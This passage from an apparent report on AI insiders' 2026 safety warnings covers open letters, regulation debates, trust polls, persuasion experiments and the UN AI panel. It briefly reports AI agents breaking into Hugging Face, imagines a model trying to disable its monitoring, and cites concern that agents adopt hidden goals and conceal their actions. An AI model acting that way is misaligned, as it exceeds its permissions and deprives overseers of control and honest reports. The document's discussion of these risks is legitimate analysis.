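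Meta's signers were closer to dissenting. On the day its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed, Mark Zuckerberg said that rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and that controlling AI tightly would mean "abandoning our values". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* treats this as a split inside Meta. The split may have been mild, because an ordinary engineer at Meta could point out that the chief scientist had signed too.

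Few signers criticised their own employer. Swante Scholz of Google did, writing that the company might be contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. Most of the others blamed competition in general, which let them describe a serious danger without accusing any manager of causing it.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the agreement between bitter rivals was striking and that people should pay attention to it. His point is fair, since a rival has little reason to help Anthropic advertise. But the companies would all benefit if the public saw the industry as responsible.

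### "They could just stop"

Many critics asked why people who set the pace of AI development needed the government to slow it. "It is their company. They could just stop," wrote Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive. Samira Khan accused the signers of signalling moral superiority without acting.

The usual reply is that stopping alone would achieve little. Suppose two companies think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe if both keep racing, 9% if only one stops, and 3% if both do. A company that stops alone gives up its market to reduce the danger by one percentage point, while an agreement reduces it by seven and leaves neither company behind. A company's managers could therefore refuse to stop alone and still be sincere in asking for a binding agreement. Vie McCoy of OpenAI made this argument when she said that the signers were asking the government for something the companies could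 not do on their own.

Competitors who agree to slow their work may break antitrust law, as two signers, Stephanie Chan of Google and Geoff Penington of OpenAI, mentioned. A government can permit such an agreement, and it is better placed to negotiate with China. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. The signers had asked for an international effort for roughly this reason, but they did not explain how to get China to join one.

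These replies explain why a company would not stop for good, but do not excuse it from smaller steps. OpenAI had pledged to pause development if a model reached the "critical" risk level in its safety policy. Several outside experts thought the Hugging Face incident might have crossed that threshold, and OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its training. So a company can stop alone for a while, and can also publish more about its training or move staff into safety research without waiting for the US government to act.

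On 3 September, five state legislators who had written AI safety laws called on the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement immediately and let third parties verify it (*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but did not see the agreement as a replacement for legislation. They did not say how the companies should deal with antitrust law. John Schulman of Thinking Machines had made much the same request when he signed the July letter.

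### Regulatory capture and the share listings

Regulatory capture is when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who opposes heavy regulation of AI, called it outrageous that the two leading AI companies wanted the government to promote limits on the whole sector. The technology founder Suhail Doshi preferred regulating companies that ship unsafe models to regulating the whole industry.

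Large companies can gain from rules that also cost them money. If safety tests cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with $100 million spends half. Rules that apply only to the biggest developers avoid much of this problem. A limit on how advanced models can be could hurt the leaders most, because the companies behind them could catch up. But if everyone had to slow down by the same amount, the leader would keep its lead.

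The July letter was too vague to show which kind of rule the signers wanted. Critics had reason to be suspicious of this vagueness, but it also makes the charge of regulatory capture hard to prove. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI signed but said he firmly opposed regulatory capture. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, argued that preparing a plan was prudent, even without knowing whether anyone would need it.

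Other critics pointed to the companies' plans to sell shares. Within two weeks in June, OpenAI and Anthropic had published warnings about uncontrolled AI, released their most powerful models yet and filed confidential listing papers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. The timing does not show that the warnings were meant for investors, and Anthropic later said little about extinction in its prospectus. But by claiming to be close to automating AI research, the companies also told investors how valuable their models might be, so that claim deserves more skepticism than their claim that they might lose control of AI.

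### Why the wording was mild

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, thought the letter was progress but "still softpedaling". He objected to the opening, where the signers wrote that a dramatically better future was possible but not guaranteed. He said experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or more than 90%. He argued that engineers who disagreed like this about a bridge would close it, and would not begin a joint statement by describing its benefits.

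Soares also complained that "emerging risks" was ambiguous, because readers would probably think of models that hack other companies, while some signers meant the end of humanity. He would have asked for the option to "stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

Mowshowitz, who supported the letter, agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate. He thought many people would not have signed if the letter had used the word "stop", and that the organisers had said about as much as they could while still attracting so many prominent people. This seems plausible, but it means the organisers partly traded the strength of the warning for signatures. The 2023 statement had named the worst danger, extinction, but included no particular policy request, while the 2026 letter included one but did not mention extinction.

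The mild wording probably hid how alarmed some signers were. Roon said separately that he would slow AI development worldwide that day if he could do it by pressing a button. Comments like this show what individual signers believed, but they aren't evidence that all 1,324 shared the same view.

### Letters that asked more of the employer

Earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees had signed a different kind of letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk for keeping its limits on military use. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, the signers asked their own companies to resist the same pressure while both were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

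Those employees asked their companies to turn down business and risk a fight with the government. Their letter did not stop Google from making its Pentagon deal in April, but it was still better evidence that the signers meant what they said, because they had publicly opposed something their managers were considering.

In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of frontier AI companies asked California's governor to sign SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of very large models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, and would have protected whistleblowers. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, so the signers who still worked there were publicly contradicting their employers. Anthropic had said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, which made signing easier for its staff. The governor vetoed the bill.

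Employees have the most influence over a company when they can threaten to leave together. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit unless the board brought Altman back, and within days it did. They also had a financial reason to want him back, since a sale of employee shares was pending. Nobody has organised a comparable threat over safety. One reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter argued that the July letter would fail because it was aimed at the government, which employees can't pressure by threatening to quit. Another, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, replied that policymakers find credible public signals extremely useful because such signals help them justify acting.

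### Amodei's proposals and Sacks's reply

Amodei was already asking for binding regulation before the July letter. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), he compared the mismatch in speed between AI and politics to that between two hobbits and a walking tree that takes a whole day to say hello. He proposed an agency, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, that could test frontier models and block dangerous releases.

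In September, days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for slower development and offered a three-part plan. Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that Altman and Elon Musk had backed him by 12 September. Hassabis also backed him. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, thought such agreement was rare but noted that other forces were still pushing the industry to speed up.

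Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could make the dangers worse, but did not want him to have so much power over the response. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to list its shares while boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. This is a good reason for someone without shares in Anthropic to design the rules and decide whether the company is following them, but it does not show that Amodei was wrong to want a slowdown.

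The venture capitalist David Sacks, the Trump administration's best-known voice on AI, told AI companies to slow down if they wanted to and to stop asking for anything in return. He thought product liability should discipline them instead of government approval of models, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, took this as proof that the companies were bluffing. Sacks also told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

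Liability could work well for ordinary harms, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It works badly if the damage exceeds the company's assets, and it would be useless after the kind of catastrophe the signers feared. Competition also weakens Sacks's argument that companies could slow down voluntarily. He was more persuasive in asking them to show that they would make some sacrifice themselves.

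In November, in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", Amodei made more specific proposals. He called for legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In the example of accelerating generations, one model's successor took six weeks to build. A 90-day wait would add six weeks to the time for testing that model if the successor could be built during the wait, or three months if it could not. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

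Axios reported in December that Sacks called this plan "regulatory capture" too. Parts of the plan fit the charge, since a rich company can pay for evaluators more easily than a start-up can. But the government could use a power to block risky training against Anthropic, and a compulsory wait would first delay whichever company had the strongest model. Anyone judging the plan would need to know which companies it covered and who would run it, and those details matter more than whether Amodei has mixed motives.

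The government was already slowing some releases before the July letter. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The administration was also working on a framework for safety testing. But delaying a release does not stop a company from using the model in its own research. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned in his comment on the July letter that rules for public models alone could leave outsiders unable to see the most advanced AI. In November, Amodei was still asking for legislation on training, so the signers did not yet have the tools they wanted.

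### Which signers risked anything

The cost of signing depended mostly on what the employer thought of the request.

| Letter | Who had to act | Employers' position | Likely cost of signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 letter, 2024 | California's governor | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill; Anthropic leaned towards it | Some for current staff of the opponents, little at Anthropic |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026 | Google and OpenAI | Both were reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon | Some, since signers were challenging a possible deal |
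| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | The US government | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it; Meta's chief executive attacked similar warnings | Little at Anthropic and OpenAI, probably more at Meta |

No company is known to have punished anyone for signing "Pacing the Frontier". Fear of their employers does not fully explain why some people signed anonymously, since dozens of them worked at Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed the same letter. They may have worried about a future employer or, if they were immigrants, about the government.

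Amodei had more to lose politically than most of his staff, because Anthropic had already been in one damaging dispute with the administration. But he also had the most to gain of any signer if the government adopted rules that suited Anthropic. Altman's support did little harm to OpenAI in the short run. A month after endorsing the letter, the company began training a more powerful model. This was consistent with the letter, which had not asked anyone to stop.

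Several signers later took a larger risk by resigning. The first-day list includes Jacob Coxon, Josh Engels, Bilal Chughtai, Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, all of whom left in September or October. Liguori resigned over Google's military contracts, so her departure is not evidence for the fears in the July letter. Coxon's departure is evidence for them, because he gave up unvested shares to make a harsher version of a warning he had already signed alongside his chief executive.

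## Surveys and experiments on whom people believe

Americans say in polls that they trust independent scientists on AI far more than they trust AI companies. Hardly any polls ask about the companies' own researchers, although those researchers gave some of the best-known warnings of 2026. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied how a speaker's position affects an audience, and their experiments suggest that a company researcher could sometimes be very persuasive.

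### What people tell pollsters

In the largest recent poll, the AI company Anthropic (2026) had YouGov ask nearly 52,000 Americans whom they trusted to make decisions about AI. Three smaller polls asked related questions: Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), from a forum whose gala sponsors include Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft; Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which the Future of Life Institute published; and Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026).

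| Poll | Sample | Question, in short | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 51,993 people aged 16 and over, November–December 2025 | Whom do you trust to decide how companies develop and people use AI? | Independent experts 43%, federal government 20%, international bodies 20%, state and local government 19%, AI companies 15% |
| Washington AI Network | 1,501 adults, May 2026 | How much do you trust each group to make decisions about AI? | "A lot" or "some": independent scientists 54%, the general public 47%, state governments 41%, Congress 36%. AI company chief executives: "a lot" 13%, "not at all" 34% |
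| Bryson Gillette | 2,000 adults, September–October 2025 | Whom do you trust most for guidance on AI safety? | University AI researchers and international bodies among the leaders; about 20% trust no one |
| Morning Consult | US adults, 2026 | Whom do you trust to use AI responsibly? (trust minus distrust) | AI companies −14, large technology companies −18, news organisations −22, federal government lower still |

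The 13% for chief executives, far below the 54% for scientists, counts only people who trust the executives "a lot". Another 34% don't trust them at all, and the remaining 53% gave some other answer. Anthropic's figures allow a fairer comparison. They are also slightly more believable because they are unflattering to Anthropic, though they support its case for independent safety testing.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of attitudes to AI and finds that small changes in wording can matter a great deal. When the Pew Research Center offered a middle answer, 37% of people chose it. Wording may also explain why AI companies rank below the federal government in Anthropic's poll but above it in Morning Consult's, since someone can reasonably think that elected officials should make the rules but would use the technology clumsily.

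The word "independent" causes a bigger problem. An independent expert by definition lacks the ties that might worry a respondent, so the high figures are weak evidence of how people would judge a professor with a Google grant. They also don't show what people would think of Yoshua Bengio if they knew who funds his institute.

The polls contain almost nothing about company researchers. Johnson (2026), in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, wrote that most voters don't trust the leaders of AI companies to decide in society's interest, but this doesn't show whether they trust the companies' research engineers. Bryson Gillette's poll comes closest, with a category for "AI company executives and engineers", but that category covers both Sam Altman and the anonymous OpenAI employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter against the company's practices.

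People also differ in whom they trust:

- Bryson Gillette tested how much people knew about what AI can already do. The 15% who knew least trusted company executives and engineers as much as university researchers. They also put technology companies first when asked who should decide about developing advanced AI.
- Among people who use AI several times a day, 44% would trust an AI chief executive's judgement on regulation over that of their member of Congress, and 34% would prefer the member of Congress. Among all adults it was 26% against 34%, and 40% weren't sure.
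- Republicans and Democrats differ in how far they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), whose researchers surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025. They did not find AI itself to be a polarised issue.
- Of the people who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects, 30% told Bryson Gillette that they trusted no one for guidance on its safety.

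The last group, the people most worried about AI, is less willing than average to take advice about it from any expert, which is a problem for anyone who wants to warn the public.

People distrust AI companies but still worry about the dangers that some of the companies' employees describe. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll from September 2026, 73% of Americans said they were concerned about AI's potential threat to human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Jacob Coxon's resignation and the chief executives' calls for a slowdown had dominated the news that month. But people might have formed these views from films or from using chatbots, so the poll can't show that they believed the insiders.

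### Industry money and the atomic scientists' standing

The Pew Research Center asked 4,464 American adults in January 2019 what would change their trust in scientific findings. 58% said they would trust research less if an industry group had paid for it, and 57% said they would trust it more if the researchers made their data public. Pew asked about science in general, but the answers suggest that an AI company would have to make its data public for people to take its safety research seriously, and AI companies have been becoming less open.

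No surviving poll from the 1940s seems to have asked Americans whether they believed the atomic scientists' warnings. The nearest evidence is a 1947 survey in which the National Opinion Research Center asked 2,920 people to rate the standing of 90 occupations. Those who rated nuclear physicists put them fairly high, with a score of 86 out of 100, but 51% said they didn't know where to place them. By 1963 the score had risen to 92 and only 10% didn't know. The survey measured prestige rather than trust, and people might have recognised "atomic scientist" more easily than "nuclear physicist". Still, since about half of the public couldn't place the profession two years after Hiroshima, the campaigners' fame may not have spread as far beyond Washington as their admirers assume.

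### Do company researchers hold different beliefs?

In the best-known survey of AI researchers' views on risk, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 published researchers in late 2023. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The survey doesn't settle whether researchers in companies and universities give the same answers, and the figures newspapers quote combine the two groups. If their answers were the same, listeners would have less reason to ask who employs a researcher.

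In a 2025 report, Pew compared the views of AI experts by employer, surveying about 1,000 people found through the programmes of AI conferences. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The difference is large, but it concerns the companies' conduct rather than the danger of the technology. It also has at least three plausible explanations: people who trust the industry are more likely to join it, employees see safety work that outsiders don't, and people generally think well of whoever pays them. A single survey can't distinguish between these. A better test would be to ask researchers the same questions before and after they change jobs.

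Even among company experts, nearly four in ten had little confidence in the industry, so listeners would often be wrong to assume that a company researcher will defend it.

Experts as a group are also less pessimistic than the public on many subjects. Stanford HAI reports that 73% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on jobs, compared with 23% of the public. For medical care, the figures were 84% and 44%. Experts who warn of catastrophe therefore come from a group that is generally more optimistic than its audience, at least about AI's effects on work and health.

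In August 2026, Anthropic compared its staff's expectations of AI with the public's. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. The samples were 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026).

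The public and the staff largely agreed about what AI could already do. In both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. Sacher and colleagues therefore think the two groups disagree about how fast AI will improve rather than how an economy works. When they put each person's answers into an economic model, the median forecast for US growth in 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff.

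Anthropic designed the survey, employed the people who ran it and supplied one of the two groups. Only about a quarter of the staff seem to have answered, and those most excited about AI may have been more likely to reply. The staff also own shares that would be worth much more if their forecasts came true. They may still be right, because they use newer models and use them more. 59% of the staff said that AI cut a task to a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. Anyone can check the forecasts in 2030. The survey included no university AI researchers, so it can't separate the effect of working at Anthropic from that of being an expert.

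### Speakers who surprise their audience

Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams published an experiment in 1966 on speakers who argue against their own interests. Students read an interview in which either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor argued that the courts should have more power or less. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* uses the study to show that people trust a speaker who has nothing to gain.

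Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken published an experiment in 1978 on how listeners reach such judgements. Wood described it in her master's thesis, *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (1978). The participants read about a small western town whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal quickly and risk financial trouble, or change it gradually and risk ruining the river for good. The experimenters wrote the description so that readers would begin without a preference. A lawyer running for mayor then gave a speech in favour of the environment.

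The experimenters varied what participants knew about him in two ways:

- Some learned that he had worked with environmental groups or with industry. A past with the environmentalists led them to suspect a *knowledge bias*, meaning that his position had limited or slanted what he knew.
- Others learned who was in the audience. If he was speaking to environmentalists and businesspeople who depended on tourism, they suspected a *reporting bias*, meaning that he was not free or willing to say what he really thought.

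In both cases the speech was more persuasive when the lawyer defied participants' expectations by arguing for protecting the river despite having a background in industry or addressing the company's workers. Participants apparently reasoned that the facts, rather than his background or audience, probably explained his position.

Participants who suspected a knowledge bias thought the speaker was sincere but mistaken, while those who suspected a reporting bias thought he was insincere. An AI researcher can face either reaction. Someone who has spent five years among colleagues who fear extinction may seem honest but influenced mainly by one group's ideas. A company's safety researcher who assures the public that a model is safe may seem to be saying what the employer wants. Giving up shares would help counter suspicion of a reporting bias but do little about suspicion of a knowledge bias.

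People who think AI companies hide dangers will be surprised by an employee's warning and may find it convincing, while those who think companies exaggerate their products' power will have expected it. Two people can therefore hear the same warning, agree that the employee has a stake, and change their views in opposite directions. Neither experiment tested this, because the researchers chose speakers whose interests were obvious.

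Wood also suspected that surprise makes a speaker more persuasive only up to a point. If a speaker's position is very far from the listener's own, the listener may attribute it to something other than the facts, such as an odd personality. This might make a resignation over human extinction less persuasive than one over a failed safety test, even if the speaker gives up as much in both cases.

### How much expertise makes up for suspicion

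*Source Credibility in Social Judgment* (Birnbaum and Stegner, 1979) reports five experiments that varied expertise and bias separately. Participants estimated the value of a used car after hearing from people who had examined it. These people knew a lot or a little about cars and were friends of the buyer, friends of the seller or neutral.

A simplified version of the rule that Birnbaum and Stegner tested works like this. Listeners first correct a claim for the bias they suspect. They then average it with their own view, and the speaker's expertise determines the weight *w* that the corrected claim gets:

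*new estimate = (own view + w × (claim − suspected bias)) ÷ (1 + w)*

Suppose, for illustration, that a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a new AI model is dangerous, and a speaker thinks the chance is 60%.

| Speaker | Weight | Suspected exaggeration | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted expert | 3 | None | 50% |
| Trusted amateur | 1 | None | 40% |
| Suspected expert | 3 | 20 points | 35% |
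| Suspected amateur | 1 | 20 points | 30% |

When listeners are suspicious, the expert loses 15 points and the amateur only 10, because listeners would otherwise have relied on the expert more. In this example, a suspected expert also has less influence than a trusted amateur. An insider at a frontier company would therefore gain more than most critics from removing a conflict of interest. However, the listeners in the used-car experiment knew which way a seller's friend would lean. Someone who thinks an AI employee is understating the danger to protect the company would adjust the employee's estimate upwards.

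People don't always pay this much attention to the speaker. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) gave students a message with either two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable communicator. Students who expected to discuss the topic later were persuaded more by six arguments than by two, and the communicator's likability made no difference to them. Those who expected to discuss a different topic were persuaded more by the likable communicator. Likability isn't the same as honesty, but the result suggests that an AI researcher's employer will matter most to people who are paying little attention to the argument.

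The effect of a speaker's reputation can also wear off. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, found that people at first discounted material from a source they distrusted, but did so less later, when they had stopped connecting the content with the source. According to a Macmillan psychology textbook, one of the study's articles argued for selling antihistamines without a prescription, and readers agreed more if they thought it came from a medical journal than from a popular magazine. Later researchers found that this delayed persuasion, called the sleeper effect, appears only in some conditions, such as when people learn about the bad source after reading the message. If it applies to AI, a company's reassurance or an anonymous account's exaggerated warning could become more persuasive after people forget where it came from.

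### Telling people about the money

In 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues tested how doctors use information about who funded a drug trial. They sent American internists summaries of trials of invented drugs, and 269 replied. The summaries differed in how rigorous the trial was and in whether the funder was listed as a drug company, listed as the National Institutes of Health, or not listed. Doctors' odds of being willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the National Institutes of Health had.

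The doctors applied this discount to strong trials as well as weak ones. Some caution was reasonable, given how rarely company-sponsored studies of cancer drugs reach unfavourable conclusions. But a large, well-designed trial is good evidence whoever pays for it, and the doctors could see how each trial was designed. For the same reason, a good safety study by an AI company could get less credit than it deserves.

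In another experiment, published by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore in 2005, people gave their advisers too much credit. Participants estimated the value of coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance, with help from advisers who could look closely. Advisers who were paid more for accurate estimates suggested about $16 on average. Those who were paid more for high estimates suggested about $20, or about $24 when the participants knew about this incentive.

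The participants discounted this advice, but by too little, and their own estimates rose from about $17 to $18. The advisers may have exaggerated because they expected a discount, as in Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk, or because the disclosure eased their consciences. These advisers were dealing with strangers and, unlike a well-known AI scientist, had no reputation to protect. Still, the result suggests that disclosure may not be enough to correct for a conflict of interest. If an AI researcher announces a $10 million shareholding before giving an opinion, the audience learns that it should discount the opinion but not by how much.

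Working with a university may not do much to increase trust in a company's research. John Besley and colleagues found in 2017 that people thought less of health research partnerships that included a food company, even when other partners, such as universities, also took part. Many AI papers have both company and university authors, so people may be suspicious of them too.

### Scientists who ask for a policy

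Scientists often worry that they will lose credibility if they campaign. John Kotcher and colleagues tested this in 2017 by showing 1,235 Americans one of six posts by an invented climate scientist. Some posts only described a finding, while others urged action or backed a policy. People found the scientist about equally credible in five of the six posts, including one that called for limits on carbon dioxide from coal plants. His credibility fell only when he proposed building more nuclear power stations.

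Asking for a policy therefore did the scientist little harm unless the policy was nuclear power. Perhaps many readers disliked nuclear power and judged him more harshly for supporting it. An AI researcher who called for independent safety standards, which 86% of Americans support, would probably run less risk than one who demanded a permanent ban on advanced AI. However, the experiment used a single post by a stranger, and years of campaigning could affect a scientist's reputation differently.

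Audiences seem to mind when scientists don't follow their own advice. Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber found in 2016 that people considered a climate researcher who urged them to save energy less credible, and were less willing to follow his advice, if he used a lot of energy himself. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter drew a similar complaint, that the signers could just stop. A warning from people who are still building AI may lose much of its effect, even though any hypocrisy on their part would not make AI safer.

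### Where the polls and the experiments disagree

Polls suggest that AI company employees would persuade almost nobody, but experiments suggest that they would persuade a good many people when they say something that seems to hurt their employer. The results conflict partly because pollsters ask about a whole category, such as "AI companies", and people answer with a general impression, whereas experimenters give them more information by presenting a particular person with a particular claim.

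People's stated trust in a source can also be a poor guide to how they respond to it. In the Washington AI Network's poll, AI lost every head-to-head comparison on trust, including those with large corporations and Congress. But Horne (2024), in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, found that warning labels on false news worked slightly better when they seemed to come from AI than from fact checkers, the platform or other users. Labels from all four sources reduced the 2,049 participants' trust in the false information. AI's advantage was clearest among people who distrusted news organisations.

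The experiments also have weaknesses. Most of the early ones had students read about matters that would not affect them and measured their opinions within the hour. The experiments are better evidence than the polls of why a person changes their mind, but weaker evidence of what the whole country thinks.

Neither kind of research shows who deserves to be believed. The antihistamine article made the same arguments whichever name appeared on it, and the lawyer's speech was no truer when the audience was the company's workers than when it was environmentalists. Audiences believe surprising speakers more because surprise is often a reasonable clue to honesty, but a clever speaker can arrange to look surprising, and an honest one can be predictable. Readers who knew about Bethe's consulting in 1968 might have believed him less, though the consulting would not have changed the quality of his physics.

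### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment seems to have tested the same AI warning from different speakers. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi varied what people read about AI risk, but not the speaker's employer. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) comes closer, with AI experts randomly assigned to read one of four texts: a passage on AI safety by Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid scenario by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that didn't mention existential risk. The texts differ in argument and style as well as author, so a difference in the experts' reactions wouldn't show that the author caused it.

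A proper test could give four groups of participants the same short statement, that an unreleased model had tried to disable its monitoring during a safety test. Each group would be told it came from a different speaker: a current employee with shares, a former employee who gave up shares to speak, a professor who had examined the model with a grant from the company, or one who had examined it without such a grant. Half of each group would instead read a reassurance from the same speaker that the model had behaved well. A separate sample would first need to say what they expected each speaker to claim, as some participants did in Wood's thesis, because otherwise nobody could tell which speakers had surprised their readers.

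This design has eight groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point difference between two of them, the researchers would need about 400 people in each, or 3,200 altogether. Detecting a five-point difference would take about 1,570 in each, or more than 12,500 altogether. That is a large experiment, but much smaller than Anthropic's poll. Asking the same people again a few weeks later would show whether the speaker's effect lasted.

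Researchers could also test whether knowing a speaker's position helps people judge correctly. They could collect statements that AI researchers made in 2023 about what models would be able to do by 2026, including some that proved right and some that proved wrong. One group would see only the statements, while another would also learn each speaker's job, shares and access to unreleased models. If the second group believed more of the correct statements and fewer of the wrong ones, the information would have helped. If it believed company researchers less often whether they were right or wrong, the information would have made people more suspicious but not more accurate.

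## Independent bodies that could speak for the field

The Federation, the *Bulletin* and Pugwash gave the atomic scientists a shared voice, and several newer bodies try to do something similar for AI. None of the newer bodies trains frontier models, so they have to learn about the models from published work, from the companies, or through a government's power to demand information.

### The International AI Safety Report

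Governments asked for the *International AI Safety Report* at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, and Yoshua Bengio has chaired it from the start. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated someone to an advisory panel (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed, and the independent experts had full discretion over the content. The British government commissioned the report and houses its secretariat in the UK AI Security Institute, according to the Office of the Chair. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also lists staff from Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded.

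Governments therefore pay for the work and choose the advisers, but they don't approve the text. In *Second Key Update* (2025), an interim edition, the advisers gave only technical feedback and endorsed no policy. This arrangement protects the writers from political bargaining. However, they review existing evidence and have no right to examine a model, so they can't include a worrying test result that a company keeps to itself.

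### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 (UN General Assembly, 2025). It has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They review existing research on non-military AI and may not prescribe policy.

More than 2,600 people applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General proposed 40 of them, and the Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, as Euronews reported in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against. The Inquirer quotes an American delegate who objected to the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members and to the possible influence of authoritarian governments. Ukraine abstained and raised a concern about a conflict of interest involving an expert nominated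 by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

Five of the panel's members work for large companies, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*. Joëlle Barral leads research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and the other three work for Microsoft, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank. Several more have founded smaller AI firms. A proposal from Oxford, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), had recommended a central committee of experts with no direct ties to industry or government. The Assembly instead requires candidates to disclose their financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when nominated and to keep the information current. A conflict does not disqualify them, and the resolution doesn't require the UN to publish the disclosures.

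The panel's first report, *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026), names its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the private Omidyar Network Fund. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that it doesn't give the amounts or conditions of the donations or declare the members' interests. They say these omissions are a reason for more openness, not evidence of capture. They and their publisher disclose ties of their own. Dignum sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and the magazine that published the article has taken Omidyar money.

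Their most serious criticism is that the panel relies heavily on developers' test scores and closely related forecasts, even though it warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. A panel without its own access to those systems can hardly avoid this, but it could at least say which findings come from companies and how much it discounts them.

In September the journalist Nafeez Ahmed reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest on the panel, after he investigated its ties to donors who had financed the AI companies. His article, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (2026), appeared four days after the panel published a brief on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. One such tie was already public. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, runs a research group whose donors include an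 early investor in Anthropic.

Such an investor might enjoy seeing OpenAI criticised, as might Google DeepMind and Meta. But according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel was mainly concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. If that is right, it is bad news for every company using those methods, so rivalry is a poor explanation for the warning.

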